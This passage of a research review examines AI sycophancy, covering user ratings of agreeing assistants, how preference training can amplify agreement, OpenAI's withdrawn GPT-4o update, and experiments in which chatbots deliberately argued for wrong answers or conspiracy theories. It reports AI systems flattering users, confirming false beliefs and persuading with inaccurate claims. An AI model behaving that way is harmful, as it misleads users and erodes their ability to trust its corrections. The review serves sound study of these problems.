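Assistants that agree more don't always get better ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,510 Americans to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Most of the tasks involved real payments. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then chatted with one of two chatbots before making their final choice.

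The first chatbot resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. The second had instructions to make people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share to 77%. People rated the second chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points respectively on five-point scales.

The first chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, while the second had almost no effect. On tasks with a correct answer, the first chatbot also made people more accurate than those who didn't chat. People may have noticed that extra agreement left less room for useful information, but the differences in ratings were tiny.

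Neither chatbot was designed to disagree, so these results don't contradict the finding that disagreement lowers ratings. They fit Naveed and Fain's finding that sycophantic instructions didn't raise ratings above the baseline. People seem to like how much ordinary assistants already agree with them, but more agreement doesn't raise ratings.

Praise can make an assistant that agrees with users seem less authentic. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant. It either adopted their opinion or kept giving both sides, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone. When the assistant praised people, they rated it as less authentic if it adopted their opinion (3.55 out of 7) than if it kept giving both sides (4.03). Without praise, they rated it as more authentic if it adopted their opinion (4.09) than if it gave both sides (3.71).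 People who found the assistant more authentic also tended to trust it more.

This experiment was fairly small, and the difference in tone was hard to notice. Participants rated the complimentary assistants only 0.16 points higher than the neutral ones on a measure of warmth and praise. Still, the result suggests that neutral agreement can be more convincing than effusive agreement, and also harder to spot.

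"Sycophancy" covers several behaviors that people don't judge in the same way. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and reports that some facets are associated with more trust and others with less. A single sycophancy score can therefore hide that people like one part of an assistant's behavior and dislike another.

### Visible errors, requested criticism and stakes

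Flattery also loses its appeal when people can see that the answers are wrong. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) gave 100 people a three-part task and let them use an AI model to answer the questions. Of the 50 who had standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout. Only 29 of the 50 who had a sycophantic model did the same, and this group trusted AI models less afterward. The sycophantic model agreed with users by giving factually wrong answers, so they had a reason to stop trusting it.

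People often need help to notice such errors, though. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some assistants helped people reach the right answers and others steered them to wrong ones. When participants learned the right answers as they went along, they rated the helpful assistants as more likable and reliable. Without this feedback, those ratings did not differ significantly. Feedback also reduced participants' reliance on misleading hints from 29% to 4%.

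Most users who are corrected don't get feedback like this. Someone who accepts the 25% conversion rate feels the embarrassment of being corrected but may never find out that planning around 20% would have left them 200 sales short. An assistant can make the benefit of the correction easier to see by showing what the wrong figure would have led to.

Asking for criticism might also make people value it more. In Naveed and Fain's email study, where people asked for feedback, those with the objective version added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic version, so they seem to have used the criticism. But Naveed and Fain report satisfaction ratings only for the policy discussions, so it is unknown whether people rated the objective version any better when they had asked for its criticism.

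What people say they want from AI is weaker evidence, because they can sincerely want an honest assistant and still dislike hearing that their own plan is bad. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, and *Designed to Agree* describes survey respondents who wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more.

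People should value accuracy more when the stakes are higher. Someone checking a drug dose, for example, has more reason to welcome an objection than someone chatting about a four-day workweek. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were keener to consult the chatbot about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen to consult it about moral ones. That fits the idea that people want information when a mistake would have consequences. But the experiment didn't randomly vary the stakes, so it can't show that higher stakes make disagreement more welcome.

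### Do people dislike the disagreement or the way it is expressed?

There are two main explanations for the lower ratings. People may dislike being contradicted, in which case even a tactful correction will lower an assistant's ratings somewhat. Or they may dislike how these particular assistants contradicted them, in which case better wording could prevent most of the drop.

Several results support the first explanation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a majority chose the affirming assistant even though all three had the same instructions about tone. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm style didn't significantly change the rated quality of the replies or the advantage of affirming ones. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people felt less reactance when the assistant adopted their opinion, but praise had no significant effect on it.

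None of these results is conclusive. Versions of an assistant given the same instructions about tone may still differ in tone, and Ibrahim and colleagues also removed validating language from the neutral version's replies. A warm, human-like style isn't the same as tactful disagreement. Sun and Wang's assistant never flatly contradicted anyone, since it presented both sides when it didn't agree.

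The second explanation also has some support. Rathje and colleagues found that validation was the main source of enjoyment, but validation doesn't always require agreement. An assistant can say a user's concern about costs is reasonable and still tell them their estimate is wrong. Naveed and Fain's objective version had instructions to skip unnecessary praise, so it may have missed chances to validate users while disagreeing with them. In the experiment on chatbots that objected to people's plans, a polite style made people less angry than a direct one.

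Lower trust may be a reasonable response to disagreement. Suppose a user is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). If the user and the assistant make mistakes independently, a good assistant will disagree with the user on 26% of questions and a poor one on 44%. After one disagreement, the user should put the chance that the assistant is good at 37% (26 / (26 + 44)), down from 50%. After one agreement, they should put it at 57%.

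A user who trusts a disagreeing assistant less may be drawing a sensible conclusion from limited evidence, without any hurt feelings. This can't easily explain the lower ratings for respect, because an assistant can be wrong and still be respectful. Respect fell the most of the three ratings in Naveed and Fain's study, which suggests that people were reacting to more than the chance that the assistant was wrong.

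Contradicting users probably lowers their ratings of an assistant somewhat, however polite it is, because people preferred agreement in several experiments that tried to hold tone constant or vary it separately. Tact can probably reduce this effect, but the existing studies don't show by how much.

### An experiment that would separate them

To find out, researchers could vary agreement and tone independently. Suppose many people make the same mistake as the user with two shops. Each of them would randomly get one of four replies:

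| | Plain | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees** | "Yes, the rate is 20%." | "Averaging the two is a natural step, and the rate is 20%." |
| **Disagrees** | "No, the rate is 25%, because shop B had more visitors." | "Averaging the two is a natural step, but the rate is 25%, because shop B had more visitors." |

In a real experiment, the agreeing replies would also need to include a reason, so that all four were about equally informative. Researchers would have to use many questions, including some on which the user was right, because an assistant that contradicts a correct user deserves a lower rating.

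Suppose people give plainly worded replies an average satisfaction rating of 4.4 when the replies agree with them and 3.7 when they disagree, a gap of 0.7 points. If kindly worded replies score 4.5 and 4.4, the gap shrinks to 0.1 points, and the plain wording accounted for most of it. If they score 4.5 and 3.8, kindness raises both ratings equally and the gap remains 0.7 points. Researchers need to include kind replies that agree, because without them they could mistake a general liking for kindness for evidence that kindness makes disagreement easier to take.

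This comparison needs a larger sample than Naveed and Fain's study, which had about 50 people per version in the policy discussions. With groups of the same size, the margin of error would grow from about 0.25 points to about 0.36, because it is about 1.4 times as large for a difference between two differences as for a single difference. The experiment could then fail to detect the effect of kind wording, even if it reduced the drop in ratings caused by disagreement by a third.

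Researchers can vary how an assistant disagrees. *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel in which a chatbot challenged the political positions of 1,035 Americans in three different ways. Researchers could also ask people to rate the assistant right after its reply and again after learning the correct answer. If the ratings of accurate disagreement rose the second time, that would suggest people had first rated it lower partly because they didn't know the assistant was right.

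## Ratings and records from deployed assistants

In several experiments, people rated an assistant lower when it disagreed with them. Companies that run assistants also collect ratings and use some of them to train new versions, so even a mild preference for agreement can make those versions less likely to correct users.

### How ratings become training

The usual method has three steps:

1. **People judge replies.** A user or a paid rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, or a user gives a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
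2. **A second model learns to predict those judgments.** This reward model (or preference model) gives each reply a number, called its reward, which is higher for replies that people are likely to prefer.
3. **Training favors high rewards.** The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that developers now also train on artificial examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central.

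A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects rewards to choices between two replies:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If they are equal, people should choose each reply half the time.

Suppose many people make the same mistake as the user with two shops. Each sees two replies, one agreeing that the overall rate is 20% and one correcting it to 25%. If they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the formula gives it a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the correcting reply.

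Developers usually penalize the assistant for moving too far from its original behavior, because otherwise it could produce strange text that happens to score well. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best compromise multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. An assistant that originally agreed half the time and corrected the user half the time would now agree about 98% of the time, so the 40% of users who would have chosen the correction would almost never get it.

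This calculation assumes that the reward model learned the users' preference exactly, that training reached the theoretical optimum, and that the assistant had only these two replies to choose from. It also assumes that nothing else affected the reward and that every comparison came from a mistaken user. The result is very sensitive to β. With β = 1, the assistant would agree 60% of the time, as often as users preferred it to agree. The 60% figure is an illustration, not a measurement.

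In 2023, a team led by Mrinank Sharma analyzed preference data and found that matching the user's views was one of the features that best predicted that people would prefer a reply. The assistants of that time are long out of date.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

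The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Weakening such a signal can have a large effect even if it doesn't disappear. Suppose an accuracy check gives the reply that corrects the 20% figure an extra reward of 0.5, which outweighs the 0.41 for agreement. With β = 0.1, the assistant corrects the user 72% of the time. If a developer halves the accuracy reward to 0.25, that falls to 17%. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.)

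OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. The company launched the model because of the positive response from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

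The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on user ratings, as the training did. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies, and usage. If users rate agreement too highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them.

OpenAI had access to the data, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it gave no figures. It called its findings an "early assessment" and said only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it's unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI also didn't report whether the model corrected fewer factual mistakes.

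### High ratings for misleading conversations

Sharma and colleagues compared user ratings with a broader kind of harm in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. An AI classifier reviewed 1.5 million conversations and found severe potential for false beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. In some of these, Claude told users who believed they were being persecuted that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

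The researchers then ran the same classifier on more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than rated interactions in general.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-ups was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

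This is probably because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people who have just adopted a false belief don't. Ratings can therefore penalize an assistant for errors that users notice but not for those they miss, and users usually miss a failure to correct them. For example, someone who leaves with an uncorrected 20% on their slide has no reason to press thumbs-down.

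This comparison has several weaknesses. Only some users gave ratings, and they rated whole conversations, so it's unclear which reply they liked. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them. Many of the flagged conversations also involved something other than an uncorrected mistake, such as Claude making a personal decision for the user.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward this kind of behavior. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations designed to elicit it, kept the 360 most likely to do so, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these replies. The share of harmful replies among those picked barely changed as the sets grew.

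So a preference for agreement in raw ratings doesn't always grow as it does in the 58-to-1 example. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and other information may have offset any bias in users' choices. But the preference model didn't reduce the harmful replies either. The AI grader also sometimes scored identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best".

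### How users respond to objections

Conversation logs show how people respond to an assistant's objections when no researcher has asked them to keep reading. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared how often users argued back after an assistant challenged their position with how often they did so after it endorsed their position. It also tested Luna, an AI playing the user. Another AI judged whether the assistant was right.

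| Assistant's reply | Real users who argued back | Luna arguing back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users argued back after only about one in five challenges, though open resistance is still more common after disagreement than after agreement. Whether the assistant was right seemed to make little difference to real users, but it made a large difference to Luna. A developer who tests corrections on simulated users could therefore overestimate how much being right helps.

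However, real users may be better at recognizing mistaken challenges than the table suggests. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled 150 of the challenges, and users had argued back after 14% of those it labeled correct and 27% of those it labeled incorrect. The two judges agreed only moderately, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis.

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and found "friction" in 49.7% of them. They defined friction as anything that slows a user's progress, including vague requests, files that Claude couldn't open and Claude's errors, so objections to a user's mistake may be a small part of it.

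In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users tried to resolve the problem, most often by correcting the misunderstanding or rewording their request. Across all the conversations, the classifier labeled 81.5% of users blunt, meaning that they gave terse commands, and only 0.9% rude.

Arguing with Claude often seemed to help, with a productive outcome in 81.5% of the conversations where users challenged its reasoning and 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. Users who argue back after a correction may therefore be working through it rather than simply rejecting it.

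But an AI classifier labeled outcomes as productive or not. If a user wrongly insists on 20% and the assistant gives in, the conversation may continue smoothly and look productive. The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. Shao and colleagues checked it on ten public conversations per category, and it initially matched human labels 56% of the time. They then revised its instructions until it matched all the labels on those same conversations, which doesn't show how accurate it is on others.

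### Fact-checking bots in public conversations

On X, people can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

A public fact-check involves at least two people, one who wrote the post and one who doubts it and asks Grok about it. If Grok calls the post false, it agrees with the doubter and corrects the writer, who didn't ask. If Grok calls the post true, it contradicts the doubter.

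Grok often contradicts people who doubt a post. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true. About a quarter of the requests seemed to be rhetorical or contained no real question, as when someone asks "is this true?" to mock the author. Excluding those requests raised the share called true to 53.2%.

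Only 30.4% of these answers named a source or included a link that readers could check. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Some people who weren't persuaded in the component experiments had asked for sources.

We can't tell from the requests how many people believed the answer. Renault and colleagues tested this in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But people in a survey have no audience, and the post being checked isn't their own.

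Repeat use is hard to interpret as a sign that people find the bot helpful. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first months on X in 2025. About 18% were requests to verify something, and 76.8% of all users appeared only once. These users may have disliked the answer or had nothing more to ask. The researchers also had only a sample of Grok's replies, so someone who used it several times could still appear once.

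One small study suggests that correcting people through a bot attracts less hostility. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 corrections on five heated topics, half written by people and half made by calling on Grok. Within 24 hours, 72% of the human corrections had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the Grok corrections.

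The gap is too large to be chance, but Grok may not fully explain it. People who call on a bot may be calmer or choose different posts to correct. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies usually reach small audiences, so fewer people may have seen them and had the chance to attack the corrector. And someone who doesn't insult a corrector hasn't necessarily accepted the correction.

Once users add the Taiwanese fact-checking bot Auntie Meiyu to a group chat on the messaging app LINE, it replies unprompted with verified information when someone posts questionable claims. This makes it more likely to reach people who wouldn't have checked for themselves. But it also corrects them in front of friends or relatives, which is a greater face threat than a private correction.

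### What logs leave out

Logs record what people type, which may not show whether they accepted a correction. Suppose an assistant tells two users with the same shops that the overall rate is 25%, not the 20% on their slides, and both reply "ok thanks". One fixes the slide, but the other thinks the assistant has misunderstood and leaves it unchanged. Their conversations are identical, so counting either as an accepted correction would be a guess.

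Someone who leaves without replying is even harder to classify, because they may be satisfied, annoyed or busy with something else. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user came back the next day with the same mistake.

Logs also often don't show whether the user was wrong. If the user with two shops wanted each shop to count equally but never mentioned it, an AI judge reading the conversation has no more information than the assistant did and may make the same mistake. A study could then count a user who rightly ignored a bad correction as someone who resisted a good one.

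These gaps make it hard to use logs to compare styles of correction. For example, assistants may soften their wording when a user already seems upset, so if users argue more after soft corrections, their mood could be the reason. To avoid this problem, a company could randomly vary the wording for real users and ask some of them afterward what they believed.

### What developers have proposed

OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by promising to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

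In theory, a small change in ratings could have a large effect on training. Suppose users compare the two replies again after seeing next year's sales, and the share preferring the agreeing one falls from 60% to 45%. With β = 0.1, training would then favor the correction by about 7 to 1. Ratings would shift this way only if users discovered the mistake.

The company also planned to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. This could help people who want direct criticism, but others could use it to avoid being corrected.

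In its later account, OpenAI said it planned to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when users in a trial liked the model. That rule would have applied to the April update, but it works only if someone recognizes the problem and is willing to overrule good ratings.

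Sharma and colleagues suggest training preference models on how users fare in the long term and having assistants check in with users occasionally. They didn't test either idea, and their preference-model experiment examined only an existing model.

OpenAI's later account reports no measured results for its remedies either. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the thumbs signal and one without, and give both the same set of mistaken requests. The difference in how often they pushed back would show how much the ratings discouraged corrections. The test set should also include requests from users who are right, because otherwise a model that objects to everyone would get a perfect score.

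## When the AI's correction is wrong

People often change their minds after an AI corrects them, but not necessarily because the correction is true. In most debunking trials the AI argued for the truth (a fact-checker found almost no false claims in the 2024 trial), so those trials can't distinguish the effect of being right from the effect of arguing well. To separate the two, researchers have to vary whether the AI is right.

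Even a very accurate assistant can make many mistaken corrections, because users are often right too. Suppose a user and an assistant each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, make their mistakes independently, and the assistant objects whenever they disagree. The assistant will correctly object on 9% of questions (0.1 × 0.9) and mistakenly object on another 9%, so half of its objections will be mistaken. If the user is an expert who gets 98% right, about five in six objections will be mistaken.

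### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments on whether people learn to ignore an AI that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and people typically got about half right. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

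The adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or never right, which established its track record. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth (newer models have since replaced both).

Some participants got feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question in the first three experiments.

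| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: the participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: the participant was sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: the participant was sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, people followed an adviser more if it had been right before. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, since each group had only about 50 people.)

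The 67% is the most worrying number in the table because it reflects misplaced trust. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was whichever one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Two-thirds of the people who had seen the adviser get four questions right let it talk them out of their correct answer. Feedback can leave people more exposed to the occasional mistake of an AI that is usually right, even though it protects them from one that is usually wrong.

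An adviser's bad record didn't always stop people from following it. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants adopted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants had been so unsure of their own answers.

Without feedback, people seem to have noticed some of the errors without acting on them. In Experiment 2, they rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes than the never-right one (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

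The experiments have some limits. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, the first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The advisers were also deliberately set up to be wrong, and an assistant that makes an unintentional mistake may argue for it differently.

### Human advisers, hints and flattery

In the fourth experiment, 263 people discussed the five questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Those advised by GPT-5 ended up with its answer 83% of the time, and those advised by a human ended up with that person's answer 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, before having a track record, the gap was wider, at 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for the human.

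People trusted the AI from the beginning, so their trust could fall further than it could rise. On the last question, 90% followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand, which may have made a good record less persuasive.

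Giving reasons makes a correction more convincing, even when the correction is wrong. In Experiment 3, some participants got a hint that named an answer without giving a reason, while others had a conversation with the AI. On the fifth question, 17% of the hint group adopted the false answer they were given, compared with 42% of the conversation group.

The researchers also used an AI to label the strategies in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. When the AI's first message flattered the participant, the odds that they would switch were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers didn't vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 was still very persuasive on the same questions, though it used flattery in only 8% of conversations,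 compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

Corrections that acknowledged the other person's view, as in "I get why you'd think that", tended to fail more often when the researchers looked at this strategy alone. This is weak evidence against softening corrections, because the AI acknowledged people's views more often when it was defending a false answer. The association with failure was also no longer significant when they analyzed all the strategies together.

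### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theory

A fairer test of whether truth persuades is to have the same AI argue both sides. Costello and colleagues did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. The AI then argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

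| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two studies, the AI raised and lowered belief by about the same amount on average. But with the version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards, belief fell by 40 points or more for 16% of those who heard the case against their theory, and rose by that much for only 7% of those who heard the case for it. Many people became a little more convinced after hearing the false case, while a smaller number largely abandoned the theory after hearing the true one.

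People liked the misleading AI, which promoted a theory, at least as much as the AI that argued against one. In the first study, general trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI promoted a theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. Participants also thought the misleading AI's arguments were stronger and no more biased. They had chosen theories they half believed, so this fits the finding that people rate assistants higher for agreeing with them. The result is not entirely settled, because the difference in trust was only marginal in the second study, and the AI that argued against the theories received higher ratings in a pooled analysis in the same paper.

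The harm was reversible. After the experiment, everyone who had heard the false case learned that the AI might have deceived them, and a second AI rebutted its claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, from an AI that had the whole transcript, along with an admission from the researchers. People misled by an ordinary chatbot rarely get any of these.

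Telling the AI to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them roughly intact. This was partly because it refused to argue for the theory, or ended up arguing against it, in about 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it was also less convincing. It still raised belief a little, because accurate facts can mislead when an AI picks them selectively and leaves out the context, and fact-checking each claim wouldn't catch this.

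GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly didn't promote theories when told to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the study and may behave differently. Still, the result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists being used this way.

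The fourth study, with 1,272 people, also measured what participants would tell others. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After the false case, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could have been chance, and by even less with Gemini.

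A false argument changed what people privately believed much more than what they were willing to say in public. Perhaps people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. But the posts were never published, and people can still act on a false belief they keep private.

### How persuasion can cost accuracy

Evidence is the main reason debunking works, but having an assistant supply as much of it as possible is risky, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) show in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

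Models were 27% more persuasive when they focused on facts and evidence than when they simply tried to persuade. But the most persuasive models were less accurate when they focused on facts. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it focused on facts, compared with 78% when it didn't. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all set-ups.

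The false claims don't seem to have done the persuading. When the researchers had one model use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims were not linked to extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It looks as if piling up claims persuades people, and the errors come along with the pile. (Perhaps the models use up the solid facts and keep going.)

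If that's right, an assistant can be both accurate and convincing by making fewer claims. The concise AI in the component experiments did this without losing its effect.

Training could still create the problem by accident. Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies from open models according to how persuasive another model predicted they would be. The replies became 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points, even though nobody had asked for falsehoods. A developer who rewarded an assistant whenever users accepted its corrections might get a similar result.

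### Mistaken fact-checks of the news

Fact-checks of headlines show what happens when an AI is wrong by accident. In an early study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. It recognized 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Of the 20 true ones, it called only three true, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

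When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. Overall, the AI's fact-checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks improved their ability to do so by 18 points. The result mostly reflects the old model's poor accuracy, and the 12.75-point figure is based on only four headlines.

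Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people still follow the ones they make. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, had 705 Americans check headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Each chatbot was told to lean left or right and could use only fact-checking sites and news outlets with that leaning. The chatbots correctly judged 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the chatbot and the experiment.

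In the first of two experiments, a correct verdict raised trust in a true headline by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and a mistaken one lowered it by 0.96. The second experiment gave almost the same result. For false headlines, correct verdicts changed trust more than mistaken ones did. Correct verdicts lowered it by 0.78 points in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second, while mistaken ones raised it by 0.45 and 0.27.

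The chatbot's mistakes weren't random, so the headlines it got wrong may have been the hardest to judge. Even so, these results help explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about AI fact-checks. In both, people tended to move toward whatever the AI told them, and fact-checks from GPT-5.1 helped on balance because it was usually right.

It also made little difference whether the chatbot seemed to share the participant's politics. This helps when a correction is accurate, but it also means that distrusting a chatbot's politics doesn't protect people from mistaken corrections.

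Breaking news is a harder test, because reliable reports are scarce. During India's four-day conflict with Pakistan, people who asked chatbots to check rumors on social media got more falsehoods, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*

### Does the truth have an advantage?

Some people mostly accept true corrections and reject false ones, because true claims have more and better evidence behind them. Others respond to whatever looks like evidence and can't check it during a conversation.

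A quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, which paid people for correct answers, offers some evidence that people can recognize an AI's wrong answers. Participants chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. This gap overstates how well they judged Claude's answers, because they would have got about 70% of the questions right without help. A fairer measure is how often Claude changed their answers. It corrected about 41% of the answers people would have got wrong alone and made wrong about 22% of those they would have got right.

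But Claude may have talked people out of fewer correct answers because they already knew some of them. Jones and colleagues found that being right helped the AI more when people were confident in their original answer. Across conversations in which the AI's record couldn't affect the result, it persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The estimated gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and correct kept their answers.

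Bare hints showed no such advantage, even when people were confident. Conversation therefore seems to help people spot a false argument, probably because they can see it contradict itself or clash with what they know.

This protection is modest, because people usually ask an assistant about things they don't know. Their confidence isn't a reliable guide either. In these experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions.

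The evidence therefore favors the pessimistic view for the people who most need help. People who know the subject can often resist a mistaken correction, but those who don't depend mainly on the AI being right. The user with two shops is better placed than most because they can redo the division themselves. An assistant that shows its calculation makes it possible for the user to reject a wrong correction.

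### Which safeguards help

General warnings appear to have little effect. In the experiments with advisers, participants read beforehand that the adviser might be wrong and was meant to make them think critically, but most still followed its advice when they were unsure.

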